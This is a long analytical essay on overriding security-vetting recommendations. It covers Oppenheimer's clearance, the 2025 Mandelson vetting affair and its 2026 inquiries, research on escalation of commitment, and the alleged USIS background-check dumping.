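Five weeks after the order, Oppenheimer told security officers about an approach from Soviet sympathisers. Some months earlier a friend, Haakon Chevalier, had sounded him out about passing information on the project to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer had given Chevalier nothing but had failed to report the approach promptly. When he did, he hid that he was the person approached, and he refused to name Chevalier until a superior ordered him to months later. *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R.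 Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953) set out these events when the government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance ten years later.

The project could not keep Oppenheimer from the secrets of the laboratory he directed, so it put him under surveillance. John Lansdale, one of the project's security officers, testified that his staff opened Oppenheimer's mail and followed him whenever he left the site (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

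### The revocation of 1954 and its reversal

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had taken over the nuclear programme. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional official, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his clearance in December. The charges again cited his prewar associations and the Chevalier affair, and added that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

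Polenberg argues that President Eisenhower's administration acted less from fear of Oppenheimer than from fear that Senator Joseph McCarthy would attack it for doing nothing. If so, political pressure distorted this decision too, but towards refusal. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone while his case was before the commission's security board. After a hearing of about four weeks, the board voted two to one against him. On 29 June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one to deny him access, as the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced. The dissenter, Henry Smyth, found no indication in the record that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

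Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer if he were a commissioner applying the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. He read the act as ruling out anyone who might reasonably be a danger, even if the chance was only 5 or 10 per cent, and however useful the person was. This was consistent with his 1943 order to clear Oppenheimer, because he had then been weighing the risk against the need for him. An adjudicator can sensibly apply a standard that strict, provided that somebody above him has the authority to consider the need and has to answer for the result.

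In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision. She said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own regulations, and that more evidence of bias had since emerged. These findings concern how the commission treated Oppenheimer and do not show that the security officers of 1943 were wrong to worry about him.

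### Does the result prove Groves right?

Oppenheimer's laboratory built the bomb, and no one has shown that he gave secrets to the Soviet Union. This is only weak evidence that Groves made a good decision, if most bad decisions would have ended the same way. Suppose that a sound override carries a 5 per cent chance of betrayal and a reckless one 30 per cent. An observer who first thinks the two equally likely and then sees no betrayal should raise the probability that the override was sound only from 50 to about 58 per cent.

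The success of the bomb shows that Oppenheimer could do the work, but it is less clear that nobody else could have. Groves had doubts when he first considered him. By July 1943 Oppenheimer was already running the laboratory, and replacing him would have delayed the project by months during the war. He was essential partly because Groves had put him in the post before anyone cleared him. Rob Porter's superiors similarly came to depend on him while his case was still open.

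Clearance also gave little protection against the worst leak. At his hearing, Oppenheimer called Klaus Fuchs by far the gravest known source of leaked information. Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, had come with the British team, and the British had vouched for him. Refusing Oppenheimer would not have stopped Fuchs. The comparison suggests that the officers' attention to old friendships was a poor guide to who would spy, though one failure of vetting doesn't excuse overriding a warning about someone else.

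Groves's decision to clear Oppenheimer looks good mainly because of how he made it, rather than how it turned out. He read the evidence himself and considered who else could do the job. He was also responsible for both the bomb and its secrecy, so he would have suffered from either a wrong refusal or a wrong clearance. In Kushner's case, the president wanted him as an adviser and the security office was responsible for protecting secrets, but neither publicly accepted responsibility for weighing his value against the security risk.

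| Element | Oppenheimer, 1943 | Kushner, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk found | Groves read the evidence, but his order did not describe it | Adjudicators listed several concerns; Kline reportedly answered in one line |
| Why this person | "Absolutely essential," with the alternatives explained only in a later memoir | No reason reported |
| Conditions | None in the order; surveillance in practice | None reported; the CIA separately withheld SCI |
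| Who took responsibility | Groves, in a signed order | Kline's initials; Trump denied a reported order |
| When to review | No date | No date reported |

Groves's order was a poor model. It was shorter than the engineer's one-page record and left out the conditions and the review date. He also wrote it partly to stop people arguing, which is the hardest part to defend. Oppenheimer's misleading account of the Chevalier approach in August gave the project evidence that he would deceive security officers to protect a friend. Groves could not have weighed that evidence in July. He might well have kept Oppenheimer anyway, with the laboratory at work and the war going on, but his order did not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

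## A worked case: Peter Mandelson's vetting

In January 2025 the British Foreign Office cleared Peter Mandelson against UKSV's recommendation. Far more of the record is public than in Kushner's case. On 4 February 2026 the House of Commons passed a Humble Address, a motion that required the government to hand over papers on his appointment as ambassador to Washington. The Foreign Affairs Committee then questioned several of the officials in public. Mandelson, a former Labour Cabinet minister who sat in the House of Lords, had founded and chaired an advisory firm, Global Counsel.

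| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The Cabinet Secretary advises the prime minister to complete clearance before announcing a political appointee |
| 15 December 2024 | The prime minister's office tells the Foreign Office that he has chosen Mandelson |
| 20 December 2024 | The government announces the appointment |
| 23 December 2024 | Officials agree that Mandelson needs developed vetting (DV) |
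| 20 January 2025 | Sir Olly Robbins takes over as head of the Foreign Office; Donald Trump becomes president |
| 28 January 2025 | UKSV recommends refusal |
| 29 January 2025 | Robbins agrees that the Foreign Office should grant clearance |
| 11 September 2025 | The prime minister dismisses Mandelson |
| 14 April 2026 | The prime minister learns what UKSV recommended |

### Announcing first and vetting afterwards

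Simon Case, then Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, advised that vetting a political appointee before the announcement was the safest course. Keir Starmer announced Mandelson's appointment before the vetting. Catherine Little, who gathered the government's papers, had by April 2026 found no record of why Starmer did not take the advice. Robbins could only guess at the reason, suggesting in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 21 April that Starmer may have thought no further process would tell him much about such a well-known man.

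Starmer had already received a due diligence report from the Cabinet Office on the risks to the government's reputation. It covered Mandelson's earlier departures from office, relations with China, and his links to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in prison in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex crimes. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the committee, described such reports as little more than a bundle of public material. The report was no substitute for DV, which is meant to find weaknesses that a hostile state could use and relies on what applicants and their referees say in confidence.

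The problem rarely arises, because most new ambassadors are diplomats who already hold DV. Political appointees sometimes hold it too. Robbins told a parliamentary hearing in November 2025 that Lord Llewellyn had DV from his time as chief of staff in No. 10, the prime minister's office, before he became an ambassador. Robbins thought that another outsider, Sir George Hollingbery, had probably been appointed subject to clearance. So there was some precedent for choosing an ambassador before vetting was complete, provided everyone understood that the appointment depended on clearance.

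The announcement of 20 December set no such condition. According to Robbins, it stated that Mandelson would take up the post early in the new year and did not mention vetting. A press line from the same day, published in the Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026), did describe the appointment as "subject to the usual processes." But officials wrote it to answer questions about his business interests, so it is weak evidence that anyone in No. 10 regarded the vetting as a real test.

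No. 10 asked the Foreign Office in writing to make the arrangements "at pace" and complete the handover before Trump's inauguration. By the time Robbins arrived, the King had approved the appointment. Washington had formally accepted Mandelson too, with one working day of the Biden administration left. Robbins told MPs that changing the nominee after that would have damaged relations with the United States. Each of these steps made a refusal more damaging but gave the government no new information about whether Mandelson was safe to trust.

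Waiting for the vetting to finish would have delayed the government by about a month. UKSV took 36 days from the date officials decided that Mandelson required DV. At the same speed, vetting that began on 15 December, when the Foreign Office first heard his name, would have finished on inauguration day. Mandelson would have missed the start of the Trump presidency, as he did in any case. Karen Pierce, the serving ambassador, had told the Foreign Office that she was willing to stay a little longer if necessary.

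### The argument over whether he needed vetting

For several days around the announcement, officials disagreed about whether Mandelson had to go through DV. Robbins had not yet started, but his colleagues told him that the Cabinet Office saw no need for it, because Mandelson was a peer and a member of the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians and judges who formally advise the monarch. The Foreign Office then insisted on it.

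Little gave a milder version in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 23 April. In the emails she had read, Foreign Office security staff assumed that a member of the Lords did not need DV and asked the Cabinet Office how the rules applied. A senior Cabinet Office security official replied that the decision was the Foreign Office's to make, but advised vetting.

Sir Philip Barton, who ran the Foreign Office at the time, largely supported Robbins. He recalled in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 28 April that the Cabinet Office had at first regarded Mandelson as a "fit and proper person" who needed no DV. Barton thought this "odd and insufficient." He had been deputy ambassador in Washington and knew that the ambassador sees some of the government's deepest secrets. But he could not say for certain who had first raised the idea.

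The Foreign Office gave the most even-handed answer, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026) summarises. The department told the committee on 27 April that security officials in both departments had questioned at different points whether Mandelson needed DV, before settling on 23 December that he did. That is compatible with both Little's emails and Barton's memory, if they relate to different stages of the exchange.

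The officials reached the right answer. The Institute for Government justifies exempting ministers on the grounds that voters elected them, and nobody had elected Mandelson to the House of Lords. But the argument had a downside because it took place after the announcement. If the Foreign Office had given way, Britain would have sent an unvetted ambassador to Washington, and nobody would have noticed from the public record at the time.

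### Access up to Secret

Mandelson began work before UKSV had finished vetting him. The Foreign Office let him enter its main building without an escort and use its computers and information up to Secret. He had an exemption for a "fit and proper person", which he received because he sat in the Lords. Barton approved the arrangement. An American interim clearance normally follows some preliminary checks on the individual, but the Foreign Office has not reported making any security checks before it exempted Mandelson.

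Barton defended the decision as necessary. Ambassadors usually have several months to prepare for a big post, but Mandelson had a few weeks before a new administration took office, and he had to read the government's plans for dealing with it. Barton told the Foreign Affairs Committee that it would have been very odd to deny the prime minister's chosen ambassador those papers.

The case for early access was reasonable, and the limit to Secret was a safeguard, but that safeguard depended on a private secretary, who was supposed to warn people before each meeting that Mandelson did not yet hold DV. Thornberry said that Mandelson carried a green pass of the kind that indicates DV, and that a photographer caught him entering the building with it on the day Robbins made his decision. Barton did not know what type of pass it was. If Thornberry is right, anyone who missed the warning and saw the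 pass would have assumed he held DV.

Robbins remembered that Mandelson had access to low-classification computers and, occasionally, to "higher-classification briefing" on particular matters. This fits the Foreign Office's account only if the briefings went no higher than Secret. Nobody has published a list of what he saw. Officials would have needed one if they had refused him clearance.

### Five weeks at the front of the queue

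The Foreign Office can ask UKSV to put about 25 cases a year through a priority process, and it used one of these places for Mandelson. Robbins was emphatic that UKSV made all its usual checks and only took Mandelson's case ahead of others. A DV case can otherwise take more than six months. If Robbins is right, most of that time must be spent waiting, and the government could have had its answer before the announcement by using the priority place earlier.

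Throughout January, No. 10's private office kept ringing the Foreign Office to ask when the clearance would arrive. Robbins told MPs that the callers asked only "when", never "whether". He would not name them because he believed they were under pressure themselves, and he said nobody in No. 10 had contacted him directly. Robbins described No. 10's attitude as "dismissive", while Barton preferred "uninterested". Barton remembered the attitude as being that Mandelson needed vetting and the Foreign Office should finish it in time.

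Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's director of security, also felt pressure for a quick result, but he does not believe it affected his professional judgement. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, confirmed that he had known No. 10 wanted to speed up the vetting, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Deputy Prime Minister and Secretary of State for Justice* (2026). Little, however, had seen no document formally confirming the level of pressure Robbins described. Her evidence barely contradicts theirs, because Robbins had already said that most of the contact was by telephone and that nobody noted every call.

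All of them describe pressure to be quick, but none describes an order to approve. Robbins pointed out that the previous few days would have been easier for him if he had claimed that No. 10 had forced his hand. This makes him more believable when he says that nobody did, but he could still be wrong about his own independence, since a person can honestly fail to notice such an influence.

### How the message changed on its way up

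On 28 January UKSV sent the Foreign Office a written summary of about ten pages. Its contents reached Robbins the next day, after passing through two spoken briefings.

| Who received it | How | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Office personnel security team | UKSV's written summary | "High concern"; recommendation of "clearance denied or withdrawn"; also a "very borderline case", with robust risk management |
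| Ian Collard, director of security | Spoken briefing from his team | The areas of risk and ways to reduce them, in what he recalls as a borderline case |
| Olly Robbins, head of the Foreign Office | Spoken briefing from Collard | A borderline case, with UKSV "leaning towards" recommending refusal, and risks that the department could manage |
| Ministers | Notice of the outcome | Mandelson had clearance |

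Part of UKSV's message reached Robbins accurately. UKSV had called the case very borderline and had discussed how to manage the risk if the Foreign Office went ahead, so Robbins was not wrong to think that UKSV's staff could see an argument for clearance. He also understood that the risks had nothing to do with Epstein.

But the phrase "leaning towards recommending" implies that UKSV was still undecided, when it had already chosen the highest of the three levels of concern and the worst of the three outcomes. Collard could not have passed on those choices exactly, because he had not read the summary either. He first saw it in September 2025.

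As a possible explanation, Robbins said that the two security teams talk many times a day, and he recalled hearing that some of UKSV's assessments had moved up or down during its internal review. "Leaning" may have fairly described an earlier conversation and not been updated when the written recommendation arrived, or somebody may have chosen a softer phrase. The public evidence doesn't show which, and Collard did not give evidence to MPs in person. Sir Adrian Fulford, the retired judge reviewing the vetting system, is understood to be looking at whether the briefing matched UKSV's view, according to GDN Online's *Key figure in Mandelson vetting row will not give evidence before MPs*.

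Thornberry asked Robbins whether he would have decided differently if he had seen the two ticked boxes. Robbins did not answer directly, but argued that UKSV designed the form for use across the whole government and that the Foreign Office needed to look at the separate findings behind the recommendation. This argument has some merit, because a single tick says little about whether a particular risk is manageable. But someone who had heard "high concern" and "denied" would have had a stronger reason to ask for the ten pages.

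Robbins did not expect to see UKSV's documents on Mandelson. In 25 years as a civil servant he had never read a UKSV document about anyone else, and under official guidance only vetting staff see the findings, except in rare cases. But Little told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the Foreign Office could have asked for any of the material behind the recommendation, because it was the final decision-maker.

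The rule protects applicants, but here it meant that the only description of UKSV's case against Mandelson came from the personnel security team, which had concluded that the Foreign Office could manage the risks. Even a conscientious official who has just decided that a risk is manageable will tend to describe it that way. Groves avoided this problem in 1943 by personally reading the interview reports on Oppenheimer. Robbins could have got much of the same protection by hearing from someone at UKSV for ten minutes.

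### The conditions on the clearance

Robbins made no note of his meeting with Collard. On 30 January Collard emailed his line manager, copying in Robbins's private office, to record the decision and some mitigations. Little said the email did not set out the risks. This was understandable, because the ordinary computer system was not secure enough for them, but she thought officials could record a high-level conclusion without revealing the contents of a vetting file. For example, the sentence "UKSV recommended refusal, and we are granting clearance subject to the following conditions" would have revealed nothing about Mandelson's private life.

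The formal record named the security directorate as the decision-maker. Robbins told MPs that he was accountable, and that Collard had brought him the case because it was borderline and prominent. Robbins also needed to know the conditions because he was about to become Mandelson's line manager. Based on the published evidence, nobody set a date for reviewing the clearance.

The conditions remain secret. In August 2026 Mike Wood, a Conservative MP, asked whether Mandelson had received clearance outright, with restrictions, or with "aftercare", meaning continued supervision. The Foreign Office replied on 8 September that it does not comment on individual personnel matters, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026).

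More is public about how the Foreign Office handled Mandelson's business interests. Robbins began discussing the Global Counsel stake with him a couple of days after the clearance. With Mandelson's permission, he also briefed the ambassador's office and senior team in Washington so that they could watch for conflicts of interest. Robbins saw this as a way to protect reputations, not strictly as a matter of national security.

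It did not work well. Mandelson was still negotiating the sale of his stake while he was ambassador, as the Liberal Democrat MP Lee Dillon complained in *More Mandelson Files Expose Further Failings* (2026). Thornberry said that the same papers, published on 26 November 2026, showed him letting Global Counsel staff advise on his speeches and offering to set up meetings at the embassy. He also held unrecorded meetings with Palantir, an American data company and Global Counsel client. Thornberry asked what meetings he had been kept out of and what information officials had withheld from him, but has had no public answer.

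These failures concern conflicts of interest, so they do not prove that the secret vetting conditions also failed, but they are discouraging evidence. Much the same people had to enforce both sets of conditions on an ambassador who outranked nearly everyone around him, and the only set outsiders can examine was loose.

Robbins was partly reassured that the authorities for STRAP, the British system for protecting the most sensitive intelligence, would assess Mandelson afresh after he had DV clearance. Robbins believed that they had approved Mandelson. A second independent check is useful, but it is a poor reason to relax about the first. There is no evidence that the STRAP authorities were likewise reassured by the Foreign Office's decision, but if they had been, each would have been relying on the other.

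### Dismissal and discovery

In September 2025, Bloomberg published emails that revealed how close Mandelson had been to Epstein. Starmer told the Commons on 10 September that "full due process" had been followed in the appointment, and dismissed Mandelson the next day. Starmer said Mandelson had given untruthful answers when Starmer's staff asked him about Epstein. The Foreign Office cut off Mandelson's access to classified material at once.

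On 15 September the Foreign Office's security team asked UKSV for documents from the file and received them the same day. Collard probably read the summary then. Robbins recalled that he too had thought of asking for the underlying papers, but that the Cabinet Office first demanded a national security reason. Little found no trace of his request.

A senior Foreign Office official had seen UKSV's recommendation in writing by the end of that month, but ministers went on describing the vetting to Parliament without knowing about it. Stephen Doughty, a minister, told the Commons on 16 September that ministers learn only the final outcome of vetting. According to Robbins, No. 10 had approved this wording and had wanted the Foreign Office to stress that ministers played no part.

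The Humble Address of February 2026 led to the recommendation's disclosure. In mid-March, Little asked Robbins for the summary and any record of how the Foreign Office had reached its decision, but he made clear that she would not get them. She then went directly to UKSV, a step she called very unusual. She read the document on 25 March, spent almost three weeks taking legal and security advice on whether she could share it, and told Starmer on 14 April. The Guardian published the story two days later, and Starmer dismissed Robbins that week.

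Robbins did not regard his refusal as a cover-up. He told the committee that UKSV's file belonged to the Cabinet Office, and that he and his senior staff had consistently argued against opening it. He said other departments agreed with them. He also said the Cabinet Office itself was worried about the consequences, and Cat Little confirmed this.

### Which leaks the police are investigating

The Metropolitan Police are investigating allegations that Mandelson leaked sensitive government information while he was a Cabinet minister during the financial crisis, some fifteen years before his vetting. Robbins told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the allegations did not emerge until months after Mandelson left Washington, and that nothing in the records available to him had revealed them.

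The override could not have caused the alleged leaks because, if they happened, they happened long before anyone at the Foreign Office considered his clearance. They could, however, raise the question of whether UKSV's investigators should have found them. Asked in general terms whether vetting might turn up information of that kind, Little said that it could, but she did not say whether it had in this case. The police investigation was still under way on 5 November, when Little (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the police wanted some documents held back to protect it.

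The dismissal is also poor evidence that UKSV was right, because Mandelson lost his post over Epstein, and Robbins understood that UKSV's main concerns were about other matters. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the risks UKSV identified led to a loss of secrets while Mandelson was ambassador. This is only weak evidence in the Foreign Office's favour, because most risky clearances do no visible harm. By May 2026 Cabinet Office security staff were internally reviewing security concerns from his time in Washington, and they have not published a result.

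### Did anyone overrule UKSV?

In a letter to the committee on the day he gave evidence, Robbins wrote that UKSV "did not 'fail' Mandelson" and that the Foreign Office did not "overrule" it (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Sir Oliver Robbins KCMG CB*, 2026). He compared UKSV to a service provider and argued that there was no decision to overrule because its advice did not bind the department.

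Starmer told the Commons on 20 April that Foreign Office officials had granted clearance "against the specific recommendation" of UKSV. He said he had asked Robbins for an explanation and had not accepted it. He also admitted that choosing Mandelson had been an error of judgement on his part. Parallel Parliament reproduces the statement as a minister repeated it in the Lords.

The two men agree about most of the facts. Their dispute turns on who the adjudicator was. If it was UKSV, the Foreign Office went against the adjudicator. If it was the Foreign Office's personnel security team, Robbins accepted his adjudicators' advice and overrode nobody. Robbins's version describes the formal procedure correctly, and Little agreed with him that officials had followed it. (They disagreed about who else used it. Robbins said that the Ministry of Defence worked in the same way, and Little said that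 it did not.)

Starmer's version is the better guide to the risk. UKSV had done the investigating and had no post to fill, while the personnel security team was part of the department that needed an ambassador. Robbins called the team's staff professional and independent, and they may well have been, but vetting is kept separate from hiring so that nobody has to take this on trust. Granting clearance against UKSV's advice needed the same justification as any other override, whatever the department called it.

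The Foreign Office told the committee that it had no comprehensive figures on how often it went against UKSV, but that doing so was "unusual but not exceptional – more than one a month." Robbins added that the disagreements ran in both directions, so in some of these cases the Foreign Office may have refused people whom UKSV would have cleared.

The figure of more than twelve cases a year is hard to judge without knowing how often UKSV recommended refusal. Suppose the Foreign Office departed from UKSV's advice twelve times a year, each time by granting clearance. It would have overruled 80 per cent of refusal recommendations if UKSV made 15 a year, but only 8 per cent if UKSV made 150. A simple count of those recommendations would show which is closer to the truth, but the department apparently did not keep one.

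### Should officials have told the prime minister?

Starmer said that officials could and should have told him about the recommendation before Mandelson took up the post, and that he would then have stopped the appointment. Robbins thought this was a dangerous misunderstanding, because applicants would be less candid if a permanent secretary might tell a minister that a case had been tricky. He noted that Lammy and a former foreign secretary, William Hague, had both said that nobody ever discussed vetting cases with them while they were in office.

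MPs raised the case of Sir Maurice Oldfield, a former head of MI6. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in 1987 that he had lost his clearance. Robbins replied that she had learned the final outcome, as ministers may, and that Mandelson's clearance was ultimately granted. The distinction is fair under the rules, but oddly, it means a prime minister may hear that his nominee has failed but not that UKSV and the Foreign Office disagreed. If the Foreign Office grants clearance despite that disagreement, he hears only that the nominee has passed.

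Thornberry suggested that Robbins could have mentioned the disagreement without giving any details. He answered that this would have shifted his responsibility onto others. Yet in April 2026 Little did nearly what Thornberry had suggested. She told Starmer that the document existed, what it recommended and how the process worked, but not its findings. So it was possible to inform him and still protect the applicant's confidences. The leak to the Guardian two days later gives Robbins's worry some support, although nobody has established who was responsible.

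Edward Morello, another member of the committee, doubted that Starmer would really have stopped the appointment. Starmer had announced it and obtained Washington's agreement without waiting for the vetting, and Morello thought this could not be reconciled with a willingness to stop it. This goes slightly too far, because the Foreign Office did not give Mandelson a contract or send him to Washington until he had DV. Starmer could still have withdrawn him on 29 January, though the retreat would have been painful and very public. Robbins said only that he did not doubt Starmer's sincerity, and that it would be nice if the record showed that No. 10 had made the appointment conditional on vetting.

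Robbins thought he would have made the same decision if the vetting had come before the announcement. But the prime minister would have been in a much better position. He could have asked whether there were any difficulties and dropped Mandelson without embarrassing the King or the American government.

### What has changed since

The first reform, announced on 9 February 2026, requires candidates for politically appointed diplomatic posts with access to highly classified material to pass vetting before the government names them. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (2026) adds that ministers' direct appointees must now make formal declarations of interests, and that those in the most important roles must also have an interview first. The rule on timing is probably the most useful change so far. It makes a refusal much less damaging, and with the priority process it need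 not delay an urgent appointment by more than a few weeks.

In Hansard's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), one speaker in the Commons said that the ambassador, the prime minister's chief of staff, the Cabinet Secretary and the head of the Foreign Office had all lost their jobs over the affair by 3 June, and predicted that the prime minister would too. Britain has since had a change of prime minister.

The Foreign Affairs Committee published *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States* on 9 July 2026. It concluded that No. 10 had essentially forced Mandelson on the Foreign Office, and that the decision had been "nothing short of disastrous", as reported in The Standard's *Mandelson appointment as US envoy disastrous for UK committee*. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, since Barton heard of the choice only after Starmer had made it. The second was reached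 with hindsight. In Hansard's *Lord Mandelson Debate* (2026), an opposing MP asked Thornberry whether she regretted once calling the appointment "inspired", and she replied that she would come to that and put it in context.

The government answered the report in October. It agreed that the head of the Foreign Office should see the name of anyone whom the prime minister or foreign secretary proposes to appoint directly, and that the department should search public sources itself. The head of the department would then advise ministers on any risks, whereas Barton never had the chance to comment. The committee also wanted to question political nominees before their appointment. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026), the Foreign Office agreed only to start discussing how this might work, and by late November the working group had still not properly started.

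The government gave no answer on vetting itself and said it was waiting for Fulford. In May it had expected him to finish within two months and had promised to publish a summary. More than four months after he was expected to finish, his report had still not appeared. The government did publish a third volume of papers on 26 November. The volume includes emails Collard sent the day after the decision and a document on candour in vetting, but the police are still holding back some material.

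Departments' power to override UKSV's advice has been suspended since April. This prevents another case like Mandelson's, but it also stops departments from correcting UKSV when it is too cautious. Robbins told MPs that he was very worried about the suspension, because diplomats often have the foreign friends and contacts that count against an applicant, and the risks that matter in the embassy in Beijing differ from those at the Food Standards Agency. If the Foreign Office had kept clearing people against UKSV's advice at its old rate of more than one a month, it would have cleared at least seven more by early December. Some of them may have been bad risks, but others may have been experienced diplomats whose risks the department knew how to manage.

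## Recognising when pressure is changing the judgement

Suspending overrides stops British departments from openly overruling UKSV, but pressure can also affect the people who write, summarise or read a finding. It rarely comes as an order, and the officials under it may not notice its effect. An auditor would therefore do better to check dates, drafts, call logs and personnel files than to rely on the officials' memories.

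### Commitment before the finding

A leader who has announced an appointee, or let one start work, has more to lose if clearance is refused. He may then judge the same derogatory information more leniently. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing choice because one made it oneself "escalation of commitment".

The standard demonstration is Barry Staw's 1976 experiment. He gave business students a case about an ailing company and had some of them put $10 million of research money into one of its two divisions. He then told all the students how each division had done over the next five years and gave them another $20 million to split. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8 per cent of the new money into their chosen division if it had done badly, but only 46 per cent if it had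 done well. The pattern was weaker among students who had inherited the first choice.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's materials, changed the subject to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average the students reinvested about 54 per cent after bad news and 55 per cent after good. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), used Staw's original case with another 365 people and found that participants gave more to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

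The experiments differed in a way that may matter for vetting. Staw asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and Białek and colleagues left that step out. A prime minister who announces an ambassador has to justify the choice in public, so his position is closer to that of Staw's students. But nobody has shown that the missing step explains the different results.

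Studies of hiring are more consistent and closer to the subject. In 1988 F. David Schoorman compared supervisors' ratings of their employees in a large public organisation. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes the results. Supervisors rated people they had helped to hire, and had wanted, more favourably than people they had no part in hiring, and rated people hired against their advice somewhat less favourably. Schoorman had no independent measure of how good the employees were, so some of the gap could be real. Supervisors may choose well, or work better with people they like.

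*Bias in Performance Ratings* (Slaughter and Greguras, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which 210 participants chose between two candidates for a sales job and later rated one person's performance. Participants inflated the ratings of the person they had chosen, but did not mark down the one they had rejected.

All these people were rating job performance, which is easier to observe than trustworthiness, and in the hiring studies the biased raters were those who had made the choice. The research therefore provides little evidence about an adjudicator who had no part in choosing the applicant. It applies much more directly to a department head who reads a recommendation to refuse someone he recruited, or to a supervisor whom investigators interview about an aide who has been working under an interim clearance for months.

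An auditor should put the announcement, the first day of access and the vetting finding in date order, and then check whether the leader had planned for a refusal. If he kept a second candidate available, or asked the current postholder to stay on until the result, he probably still thought refusal was possible.

### Asking when and never whether

A deadline tends to favour approval, even when a leader asks only when a clearance will arrive, as No. 10 did over Mandelson. A refusal usually takes longer to write, because the adjudicator has to defend it if the applicant appeals. Deadlines tend to have the same effect during the investigation. An investigator who finds an unexplained payment from abroad two days before a file is due can ask the bank about it and miss the deadline, or write down the applicant's explanation and meet it. If her managers hear from the minister's office every morning,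 she knows they would prefer her to meet the deadline.

Calls asking about a case's progress are weak evidence that pressure is changing the judgement, since any office with a vacancy will make them. Any effect should show in the case files. An auditor could compare hurried cases with ordinary ones of similar difficulty, counting the referees interviewed, follow-up enquiries opened and refusals. The same comparison across UKSV's priority cases would test Robbins's claim that they get all the usual checks.

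### USIS and the missing reviews

The best-documented example of a target displacing a check is U.S. Investigations Services (USIS). The company carried out background investigations for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which at the time handled vetting for over 100 federal agencies. USIS had done this work since the Clinton administration privatised it in 1996 and, with 6,000 employees, was the government's largest contractor of this kind, according to Vermont Public's *DOJ Alleges Fraudulent Security Checks By Firm That Vetted Snowden* (2014).

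Blake Percival, USIS's director of fieldwork services until June 2011, sued the company on the government's behalf. The Justice Department set out the government's own case in the *United States' Complaint* (2014). Each investigation consisted of one or more field reports, and the contract required a USIS reviewer to read every report and send back any that fell short. When a reviewer marked the last report "Review Complete," the computer released the case to OPM, which paid most of the fee. Fees ranged from $95 to $2,500 a case.

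The government alleged that from March 2008 to September 2012 USIS marked unreviewed reports as reviewed. The chief executive set revenue goals, and the chief financial officer worked out how many cases the company had to release to meet them. At the end of each day, staff in western Pennsylvania used a program called Blue Zone to mark and release in bulk the reports that reviewers had not reached, which they called "dumping" or "flushing." In April 2010, one of them told his supervisors that he had "flushed everything."

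By the government's count, USIS dumped at least 665,000 cases, about 40 per cent of its total. Investigators had submitted the reports in these cases, but at least one report in each had missed its review. Someone was also supposed to check the whole case before it went to the agency that would decide on the applicant. This check was often not independent, because OPM paid USIS to carry out many of these final reviews, on its own cases as well as other contractors'. The complaint contains no estimate of how many applicants would have failed if the reviews had taken place.

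OPM came close to discovering the dumping in April 2011, when it analysed one week of data. A few employees had released far more reports than their colleagues, and computer records showed that many reports marked as complete had never been opened by a reviewer. USIS replied that it reviewed everything and blamed software faults. The dumping allegedly went on for another 17 months. According to the Justice Department, the company paused it while auditors were on site and avoided dumping the types of case federal staff were likely to check. When OPM sent back deficient cases released by the man who did most of the dumping, managers also told employees not to log them.

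Meanwhile, OPM had paid USIS $11.7 million in bonuses for 2008 to 2010, and timeliness was one of the three criteria. USIS said the alleged conduct was contrary to its values, and told the Center for Public Integrity that it had appointed new leaders and tightened its controls. USIS and its parent company later settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The Justice Department announced that the companies had agreed to give up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them, in exchange for a release from liability.

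USIS is only partly an example of pressure without orders. If the government's allegations were right, managers explicitly ordered staff to skip reviews, but nobody had to order a favourable result for any applicant. A reviewer's main job was to notice what an investigator had failed to ask, so skipping the review helped applicants with something to hide more than others.

OPM's analysis also gives auditors a way to check whether a file was properly reviewed. Staff under pressure can easily tick a box without doing the work, so auditors can look at how long the file was open, what questions the reviewer sent back and what share of reports was returned. If an adjudicator approves a 200-page file four minutes after opening it, the auditor doesn't need to know who pressured her to see that she can't have reviewed it properly.

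### Softened summaries

When a finding passes through several people, each decides what to leave out. Someone who knows what the leader hopes to hear may choose the milder of two accurate words, and the next person has only that word to work from. In Mandelson's case, the finding went from "clearance denied" to "leaning towards" refusal in two spoken briefings.

People who had no part in choosing a candidate can also favour him. Angelovski and colleagues had participants answer questions on a business case and then rate one another's answers, while three outside experts rated the same answers as a benchmark. Each manager had earlier recommended one of the participants for hiring. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the manager's other employees favoured the person he had recommended, giving his choice more weight than their own reading of the answers. A security officer who knows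 that the prime minister has chosen an applicant is in a similar position, although, unlike the participants, she has professional training and a published standard or guidance to rely on.

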